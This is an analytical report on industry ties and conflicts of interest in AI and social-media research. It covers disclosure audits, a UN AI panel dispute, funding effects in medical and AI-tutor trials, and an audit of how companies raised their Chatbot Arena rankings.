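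Half of the articles had at least one author with an industry tie, though only 21% of the authors had one, because scientists publish in teams. The collection has about four different authors for every article. If teams of four formed at random from a population in which 21% have ties, 61% of the teams would include at least one person with a tie. A field with bigger teams would have a larger share of articles with ties even if its scientists were no closer to industry.

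The ties were also unevenly spread. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up each author's years of funding or collaboration with each company, so two years with both Meta and Google counted as four. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more articles in the collection almost always had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies simply approaching famous scientists, or access to company data making scientists famous, and the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

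The 49% figure depends on a definition of a tie that is broad in two ways. First, it includes collaboration, which was the most common kind of tie. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher counts for the next few years, even if she never received any money. Second, a link to any of the four companies counts, whichever platform the article is about. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defend the second choice by arguing that a study of a competitor's product would also warrant disclosure, and that findings about social media in general can affect all the firms. This argument is convincing for grants but less convincing for co-authorship, because Google and Microsoft employ many scientists who have nothing to do with social media. If only jobs and grants counted, the share would be between 8% and 49%.

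The audit also misses ties, because public records seldom show shareholdings, consulting fees or unrestricted gifts. When the team checked the records against the CVs of journal editors, they found only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. So the 49% probably includes some trivial links and leaves out some serious ones. Outsiders cannot recount with a stricter definition, because the team has kept its data private to avoid identifying individuals.

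### Editors, reviewers and the 80% estimate

The audit also identified 80 academic editors, who had handled 167 of the articles, and found that 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. They handled about a third of the 167 articles while the tie was recent enough to fall under the journal's rules, and none of the published articles mentioned it. Of the articles that editors with industry ties handled, 11% (only about six) had an author who was a current or recent co-author of the editor, compared with none for the other editors.

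Most referees are anonymous. The team could check 82 who had agreed to be named in the journal, and about 30% had a recent industry tie. Those referees may have told the editor, but their ties don't appear in any published article.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues use these figures to estimate how many articles involved someone with an industry tie at any stage. Of the 295 articles, 194 (66%) had an author or editor with a known tie. For the other 101, the team assumed two anonymous referees each. If each referee has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that neither has one is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so about half of the 101 articles would have had a referee with a tie. Adding these to the 194 gives roughly 83% of all articles. The team's statistical estimate is 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%.

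The last step relies on scientists who chose to be named, and they may differ from those who stayed anonymous. If the true rate among referees were 15%, the total would fall to about 75%, and if no referee had a tie, it would still be 66%. The broad definition of a tie affects the result more than the guess about referees does. An article counts toward the 80% if one of its referees wrote a paper with a Google employee within the journal's time limit, but that tie is far from enough to show that Google influenced the article.

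The team also sorted the articles into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines, and scarce in research on platform dynamics. The other three topics (mental health, social networks and political behaviour) had about the expected number. This pattern fits the worry that industry support draws attention towards what users do and away from how companies design their products, much as Coca-Cola's funding drew attention towards exercise. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies support people who already study misinformation.

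Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, measured by citations, news reports and policy documents combined. Topic does not seem to explain this, since articles on misinformation sharing averaged only half as many citations as those on platform dynamics.

The authors declare their own interests much more fully than is usual. Two of them gave a paid talk at Amazon. Google and Meta paid for their accommodation at conferences, and their university centre has received money and computing credit from Microsoft. The declaration lets readers judge for themselves whether these ties matter.

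### What the rules ask for

The three leading journals in the audit set different time limits on the interests authors must declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that *Nature* asks about the previous three years, *PNAS* about four and *Science* about five. NeurIPS asks about 36 months, the same period as *Nature*. The ACL required no statement from authors when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in early 2025. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the same researchers must declare their interests when they publish in a journal, and suggest a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

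| Outlet | Period that authors must cover | Grant that ended 3½ years ago | Grant that ended 4½ years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 3 years | Not declared | Not declared |
| *PNAS* | 4 years | Declared | Not declared |
| *Science* | 5 years | Declared | Declared |
| NeurIPS | 36 months | Not declared | Not declared |
| ACL conferences (early 2025) | No mandatory statement | Not declared | Not declared |

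The same history can therefore put a scientist in breach of the rules at *Science* but not at *Nature*. This also affects the audit, which applied each journal's own limit.

The difference in time limits probably matters less than the lack of checking. Journals rely on authors to report their own ties, and the audit found no clear sign that authors had become more likely to do so over the years. Scientists with ten years of industry ties declared them in about 58% of their papers, about six percentage points more than those with one year, and the difference could be due to chance. Inexperience therefore doesn't seem to explain the omissions. Some authors may sincerely believe that a joint paper with a company researcher is not a competing interest, and a form that asked specifically about collaboration would remove that excuse.

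A disclosure form for AI would also have to ask about benefits that are common in the field but rare elsewhere, such as free or pre-release access to a model, and about donated computing, which NeurIPS already covers.

### Disputed ties among policy advisers

Governments often learn about AI research from expert statements and panels, which may not follow any journal's rules. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, argues that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks used to justify far-reaching rules.

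Casper and colleagues object to the article's argument and to what it left out about its authors. They write that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl, companies that future AI regulation might affect. They argue that a policymaker who knew this might have read the article very differently.

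In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had affiliations beyond the universities listed, and that the text gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate because it names neither the authors nor the companies, and they are right that this makes the note of little use to readers. But their description of the ties as "conveniently hidden" goes beyond the evidence, because a vice president of Meta is easy to look up and the omission does not show an intention to mislead.

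*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* also calls for more transparency in how developers design their systems and for better monitoring of harm after release. Both could cost companies money, so the article does not simply serve their interests. The industry ties among its seventeen authors do not make its case for a high standard of evidence any stronger or weaker.

All five researchers with company ties also co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in *Science* with twenty authors. According to its subtitle, policy must also "facilitate the generation of" evidence. This is similar to what Casper and colleagues had demanded, so the two sides moved closer on the substance.

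The second dispute concerns the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports every year on the technology's benefits and risks. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the panel in February 2026. Governments had argued over how independent the panel should be from them, but widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

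Some members work for such companies, including a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026). These ties are public, and a panel on AI would lose useful knowledge if it excluded everyone from industry. The UN's *FAQ* says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but it does not say that these disclosures will be made public.

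Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel's report did not fill that gap. The panel's report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations by individual members. Among other international bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review the forms confidentially.

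Tucker and colleagues stress that missing declarations are "not evidence of capture". They also point out that the panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its own statements about what AI can do. Declarations would not solve this problem, and a panel with no industry ties would face it too.

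In an investigation published on 25 September by the British news outlet Byline Times, Nafeez Ahmed alleged that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the panel assesses (*UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026). According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Earlier in the year, Secretary-General António Guterres had told the panel's members in published remarks that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial and trusted.

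The alleged link is harder to judge than a salary because it runs through a third party. Suppose a wealthy donor has put money into an AI company and also supports a research institute whose director sits on the panel. The director has no contract with the company. Her conflict is serious if the donor owns shares in the company and the institute needs the next grant to survive, and slight if the donor made a single gift years ago with nothing to gain from it. A form that covers only payments from companies would miss both cases. To tell them apart, readers would need the amounts, dates and conditions that Tucker and colleagues had asked for.

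### From ties to results

An audit that only counts industry ties can't show whether papers with ties reach different conclusions from papers without them. Suppose two fields have each produced 100 papers on whether a product is safe, and half the papers in each field have an author with an industry tie. In the first field, 30 of the 50 papers with ties find the product safe, as do 30 of the 50 without. In the second, 45 of the 50 papers with ties find it safe, compared with 20 of the 50 without. The audit would report that 50% of papers have ties in both fields.

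Even in the second field, the company may not have changed anyone's findings. Industrial selection could produce the same gap, or the researchers with ties may have studied safer versions of the product. Checking whether ties are declared doesn't show whether a paper is biased either, because authors can declare everything and still write a biased paper, and a sound paper may omit a small grant that its author forgot to mention.

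Bosten and Kleinberg propose a more direct test, which would compare what researchers publish before and after they join a company. This would control for fixed differences between people, but researchers who change jobs often change topics too.

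## Do sponsored studies give different results?

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons of industry-funded medical trials with other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which analysts collect trials of one class of drug or device, group them by declared funder, and count how often each group favours the product. This works in medicine because most trial reports name their funders and many trials address nearly the same question. AI research meets neither condition well, so the medical results show how large a funding effect can be but not its size in AI.

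### Drugs and medical devices

The best-known summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and three colleagues. They pooled 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. They report risk ratios, meaning the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

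| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independent trials of a drug favour it, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64% of the sponsored trials will. The reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms is close to useless because its interval runs from a moderate disadvantage for the sponsor to a very large advantage. The last row compares how often papers word their conclusions to fit their results. If 90% of independent papers do, a ratio of 0.83 implies that about 75%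 of sponsored papers do.

The sponsored trials were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment), so careless methods do not explain the gap. But a sponsor can still influence a trial's design (Medical Xpress, 2017). For example, a trial that compared a company's new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one could mislead even if it were perfectly randomised and blinded.

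Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable results. Their data don't fully support that causal claim, because sponsors were not assigned to trials at random. A company that pays for large trials only after a drug has done well in small ones will get favourable results more often than a public funder that tests more doubtful drugs. Some of the 27% could come from good selection of drugs, but we can't tell from the review how much.

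Sponsored studies can also report smaller benefits but more favourable conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments with statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The experiments without industry money found larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored experiments (95%) had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others (75%). That difference in conclusions could be due to chance. A company still deciding whether to develop a drug has good reason to want accurate results from its animal experiments.

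### Food

The gap looks much larger in nutrition. For *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (2020), Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues examined every research article that ten leading nutrition journals published in 2018. Of 1,461 articles, 196 declared some involvement by the food industry. The team compared these with 196 randomly chosen articles that declared none, from the same journals. The main findings favoured the industry in 55.6% of the articles with declared involvement and 9.7% of those without.

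A ratio of nearly six to one is hard to dismiss, but it partly reflects what the articles were about. Nutrition journals publish many articles that cannot favour a food company, such as those on childhood obesity and sleep. Suppose that every industry-linked article tested a food or nutrient that somebody sells, but only a third of the other articles did. The 9.7% would then correspond to about 29% of the relevant articles, and the ratio would shrink to about two to one. Companies tend to fund studies of their own products, so a comparison across whole journals cannot separate the effect of funding on results from differences in what was studied.

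Other estimates for nutrition range widely. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an estimate that industry-funded studies report only 3.2% more positive findings, and Sacks and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in conclusions. The gap seems to be bigger when the product is narrower and its maker pays more directly.

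### Developers' figures and outside tests

AI research has no standard review that sorts studies by funder, as medicine has in Cochrane's. Such a review would be difficult to carry out because two trials of "ChatGPT" a year apart may test very different systems, whereas trials of a heart drug all test the same molecule. Many AI papers also appear as preprints with no funding declaration.

The available evidence is a handful of cases in which a developer and an outsider tested the same product, or at least the same kind of product. An older case involves Epic Systems, a US hospital software company, whose sepsis model warns staff when a patient may be developing this life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are commonly scored by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported scores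 between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, despite raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Models often do worse on new patients than on those their developers used, so part of the drop would probably have appeared no matter who ran the first test.

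The second case is about programming assistants. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, tested GitHub's Copilot in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They asked 95 professional programmers to write a small web server from scratch, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. Two years later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from large software projects that the developers knew well. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

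The two experiments differ in sponsor, but they also differ in almost everything else. An assistant can help a lot with a routine program in an empty folder and very little with a subtle bug in a million lines of code that the developer has worked on for years. METR's later results also changed a lot without any change of sponsor. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. It considered this weak evidence because many developers were no longer willing to do some tasks without AI and had kept those tasks out of the experiment.

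The third case is still in dispute. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine learning system could arrange the components of a computer chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too early. The San Diego team said Google had not released the data needed to repeat the pre-training.

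Google may be right that the outside test was unfair to its method, and the San Diego team may also be right that outsiders could not properly check Google's published result. Google also pointed out in its reply that another prominent critic worked for Synopsys, which sells competing chip-design software, so outside critics can have a commercial interest too.

In all three cases the company's figure was the more flattering one. But these cases are well known because the two sides disagreed, so they do not show how often outside tests confirm developers' figures. There may be many such confirmations, since they rarely make the news.

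### Three trials of AI tutors

Education offers a better comparison because several teams have recently run randomised trials of AI tutors and measured learning in the same unit, the standard deviation (SD) of students' scores. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Of three trials published in 2026, one showed a substantial gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

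Google was closely involved in the trial with the substantial gain. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the team randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classes to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini model in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, in lessons their teachers had planned. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Google.org (the company's charitable arm) and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Google DeepMind led the collaboration, Fab AI led the evaluation, and a Google employee led the writing of the report.

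Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy's website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, a small gain. The money came from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments. Khan Academy, a non-profit, explained the platform's features, helped to arrange the partnership with the schools and supplied usage data. Its founder has written that Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study.

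The study that found a loss came from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors a chatbot tutor for their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with access to the tutor than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD in the same direction and was not significant at the 5% level.

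A company found success, independent academics found little and the University of Maryland found harm, but Maryland was also testing its own product. It had designed the chatbot on top of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The university's call for volunteers, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, names a manager who had overseen the chatbot's pilot programme and who became one of the study's ten authors. The provost, also a co-author, had asked for the study before deciding whether to offer the tool across campus, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*.

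Maryland's incentives differed from a software company's, though. It was about to become the tool's main customer, and a useless chatbot would have cost it money and annoyed its students. Like a drug company running animal experiments, it had reason to want accurate results before the launch. After the trial, it kept the wider launch on hold.

### What else could explain the gap

The most obvious difference is how much students used the tools. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least 12 hours, because their teachers built lessons around it. In Tennessee, nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it messages on only a third of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice on Khan Academy without AI produces gains of about the same size. Their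 trial may therefore be better evidence about the effect of maths exercises than about the effect of AI.

At Maryland, about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that a loss of 0.37 SD in average grades isn't believable with so little use. A quick calculation supports this. If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15), which would turn a typical student into one of the worst in the course. Either access also affected the other 85%, for example because instructors taught differently, or chance differences between a small number of instructors produced much of the result.

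The products differ too. Google's tutoring feature and Khanmigo are both meant to ask questions and hold back answers. Maryland's chatbot could do this, but it answered directly by default, and only two instructors had the tutor setting on at the end of the term.

The two trials also compared AI with different alternatives. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the other classes had ordinary lessons, while in Tennessee the other students worked in small groups, often with different maths software. Gemini was therefore compared with a weaker alternative. The tests also favoured a larger effect in Sierra Leone, since half of the questions covered material from the weeks of the trial, whereas Tennessee used a general maths assessment. The margin of error in Sierra Leone is so wide that the true gain there could be as small as the one in Tennessee.

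Two more trials further weaken the link between sponsorship and results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 Middlebury College students studied an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes, with or without ChatGPT, and then took a test without it. Those who had access while studying scored 0.28 SD higher immediately and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Middlebury funded the trial, which found an effect as large as Google's without company money.

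Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build their own AI tools and found a gain of 0.32 SD. They had developed one of the platforms for those tools with a team at Google. They registered their plan in advance but made one relevant decision afterward, to drop ten course offerings whose exams did not reliably keep students from using AI. They disclose this exclusion, which is sensible for a study of learning.

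| Trial | Tool | Who paid or ran it | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini | Google.org and the Gates Foundation paid; Google and Fab AI ran it | 69% reached 12 hours | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | A foundation, two research councils and J-PAL paid | Median student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Maryland | The university's chatbot | The university built it and its staff ran the trial | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in same-course sections |
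| Middlebury | ChatGPT | The college paid | About 70% used AI | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD a week later |
| 19 universities | Instructors' own designs | Academics ran it; Google co-developed a platform | Varied by course | +0.32 SD |

The researchers' own leanings don't seem to determine the results either. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied an AI maths tutor called Goblins among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who used it regularly scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. That study was not randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were keener on maths.

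### Where a sponsor could still have mattered

Google's trial could still be biased, but its safeguards limit where. The team registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, which scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, so tampering with the scores is unlikely. Google and its partners chose the conditions, though, including a day's training for teachers and a monitor at every school to keep the devices working. A school that only buys tablets shouldn't expect the same result. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because neither the data nor the analysis code is public, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, an economists' register of experiments.

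The announcements were less cautious than the report, which postpones extensive interpretation until there are results from more trials and notes that students who were already strong at maths gained most. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* described the "positive profound effect" that AI can have on learning. A gain of 0.26 SD is large for a school programme (Li and colleagues cite a median of 0.10 SD for randomised trials in schools), but one eight-week trial with a wide margin of error is weak evidence for a "profound" effect.

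This can happen with independent studies too. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 SD, about twice the main estimate. The figure is genuine, and he explains that it comes from a secondary analysis of the effect of a full year of active participation.

Google plans to run a series of these preregistered trials in several countries and has promised to publish reports as it goes, so outsiders will be able to check for trials without a published report.

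### Overstatement without a sponsor

Comparing sponsored with independent studies assumes that the independent ones are roughly right. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*. They reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. This is mainly academic work with no product to sell. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) had compared their system with a weak baseline, meaning a method that was easier to beat than it should have been.

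A comparison can exaggerate a machine learning system's speed advantage in two ways. One is to compare programs at different levels of accuracy. Suppose a conventional program takes 100 seconds to calculate an airflow to six decimal places, and a machine learning system takes one second to get two decimal places right. The system looks 100 times faster, but if the conventional program needs only two seconds for two decimal places, the system is only twice as fast at the same accuracy. The other way is to compare the system with an outdated conventional program when a much faster one is available.

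McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom report cases where machine learning did worse. Their review shows that overstatement can be widespread where nobody has a product to promote. It doesn't show that academics overstate as much as companies do, because they did not compare authors by funding. Career pressure is a plausible cause, because a hundredfold speed-up is easier to publish than a twofold one and young researchers need publications. Honest ignorance is another, since a machine learning expert may not know which conventional program is best.

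Comparing company studies with academic ones does not measure the bias they share. If academic studies overstate a system's benefits by 20% and company studies by 25%, the company results will be only about 4% higher. A reader who took that 4% as the total bias would still trust both groups far too much.

### How to isolate a funding effect in AI

The cleanest design would assign funding by lottery. A neutral organiser could recruit 60 research teams, give them all the same fixed version of a model, and ask them to assess how well it does some job, such as summarising hospital notes. Twenty teams would receive public money. Another twenty would receive the developer's money through an intermediary and have no contact with the company. The last twenty would have an ordinary contract with the company, which could comment on their plans and drafts. Every team would choose its own tasks, comparison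 and wording, and the organiser would publish all 60 reports. People who did not know who had funded each report would then judge how favourable its results and its conclusions were.

If the two company-funded groups got different results, contact with the company would be the likely reason. If both groups' results differed from those of the publicly funded teams, company money alone would be enough to change results. Assigning teams by lottery would hide industrial selection, the effect of a company choosing which researchers to fund, so the organiser would need a fourth group of teams chosen by the company.

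Such an experiment would be affordable for benchmark tests but very expensive for classroom trials. The Sierra Leone trial had a standard error of about 0.12 SD. Researchers would need about 23 trials of that size in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a funding effect of 0.1 SD, and more if the schools differed much from one another.

A cheaper method could use comparisons that companies already publish. Suppose that company A's model beats company B's by 6 points on average in studies paid for by A, while B's model wins by 4 in studies paid for by B. If each company's funding shifts results in its own favor by the same amount, the true gap plus that shift is 6, and the true gap minus it is −4. A's model is then 1 point better, and the funding effect is 5 points. This method separates the funding effect from the quality of the products, which comparing Gemini in Sierra Leone with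 Khanmigo in Tennessee does not. It works only if both companies tested the same versions on similar tasks and published the comparisons they lost.

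## Audits of leaderboards and of the scores companies choose to report

A leaderboard should allow fairer comparisons than company studies, because one operator tests every model the same way and publishes the low scores along with the high ones. The most influential is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to the company Arena (formerly LMArena). The computer scientist Reiter (2025) points out that a high position on such a leaderboard is worth real money, especially from investors, so companies have a strong incentive to get one. In April 2025, a disputed entry from Meta and a critical audit revealed much about how companies try to raise their rankings.

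### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Each of these contests is called a battle. Ranking the models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also underlies rankings in sports and online games. It gives every model a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

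P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the set of ratings that best fits all the recorded votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half their battles against each other. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the votes include no battles between A and C.

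Ratings based on few votes are imprecise. After 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and after 3,000 votes about 6 points. A 10-point lead is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, and even a real lead of that size means winning only 51.4% of battles.

The method also needs a chain of common opponents linking all the models, a fairly stable mix of questions, and scores that nobody has selected. The auditors argued that Arena's practices put all of these conditions at risk.

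### A customised Llama 4

In early April 2025, Maverick, one of Meta's new Llama 4 models, debuted in second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

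In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The entry's full name ended in "Experimental", but few readers would have understood from this that they could not download the model. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to press reports at the time.

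The votes for the customised version were real, and its rating may have fairly measured how much people liked it. The mistake was to treat that rating as evidence about the model Meta had released.

### What the auditors found

Three weeks later Singh and colleagues published their audit, which grew out of a complaint by Cohere, the AI company that employed the lead authors. According to a passage quoted by Willison, they noticed that Cohere's model Aya Expanse was appearing in fewer battles than they expected. They asked Arena about it in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of their models.

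Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so it could benefit from evidence that Arena favours its larger competitors. It also had access that most academics lack, since it could enter its own models and had a record of the questions Arena's users asked them.

The auditors' data covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Arena's public data left out private tests, so the team ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 that prompted anonymous models to identify themselves, and collected 5,864 battles. Besides Meta's 27 private versions, the team found ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from universities. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

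The counts are approximate because models can misidentify themselves. One of Arena's own experimental systems identified itself as ChatGPT, and another as a model trained by Google. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply, however. Meta was about to launch Llama 4 at the time, so another company might have had the highest count in a survey from a different quarter.

The auditors could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not show that Meta had published its highest score, or how much it would have gained by doing so. To find out how much luck could affect a score, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

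The error ranges for the two copies' scores, 1030 to 1073 and 1046 to 1088, overlap widely. If these are the usual 95% ranges, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

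### Who gets the users' questions

The audit's second complaint was that Arena's data was shared unevenly. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every question users put to that model, which helps the company learn what they ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

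LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the company showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often had several of these models. This would give the companies that were already ahead the most data, even without any favouritism.

The audit's comparison of companies' busiest days is weaker than it looks. On those days, single models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 of the 100 battles sampled on one day in February 2025, just after it released the model, and Arena's rules gave new models extra battles. A company with many models also has more chances for one of them to have an unusually busy day.

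To test whether training on Arena data could raise a score, the team trained three copies of a Cohere model on different mixtures of examples. Arena battles made up none of the first mixture, 30% of the second and 70% of the third. An OpenAI model then compared each copy's answers with those of a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 hard questions from Arena users. The first copy won 23.5% of the comparisons, the second 42.7% and the third 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not improved the model's general knowledge.

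The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative increase of 112%. LMArena objected that this did not measure performance on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions and a computer had judged the answers. The objection is fair, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version explicitly ties the 112% to ArenaHard. The experiment still makes an advantage on the leaderboard plausible, since Arena's users often repeat questions. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

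The third complaint was that Arena had quietly stopped showing many models. In spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models hardly ever appeared in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions. The share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would look worse than it was.

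### How much private testing is worth

The two sides disagreed most about how many points a company could gain by testing many versions. In their preprint, Singh and colleagues give two different estimates from their simulations, one that testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score and another that testing 20 adds about 50.

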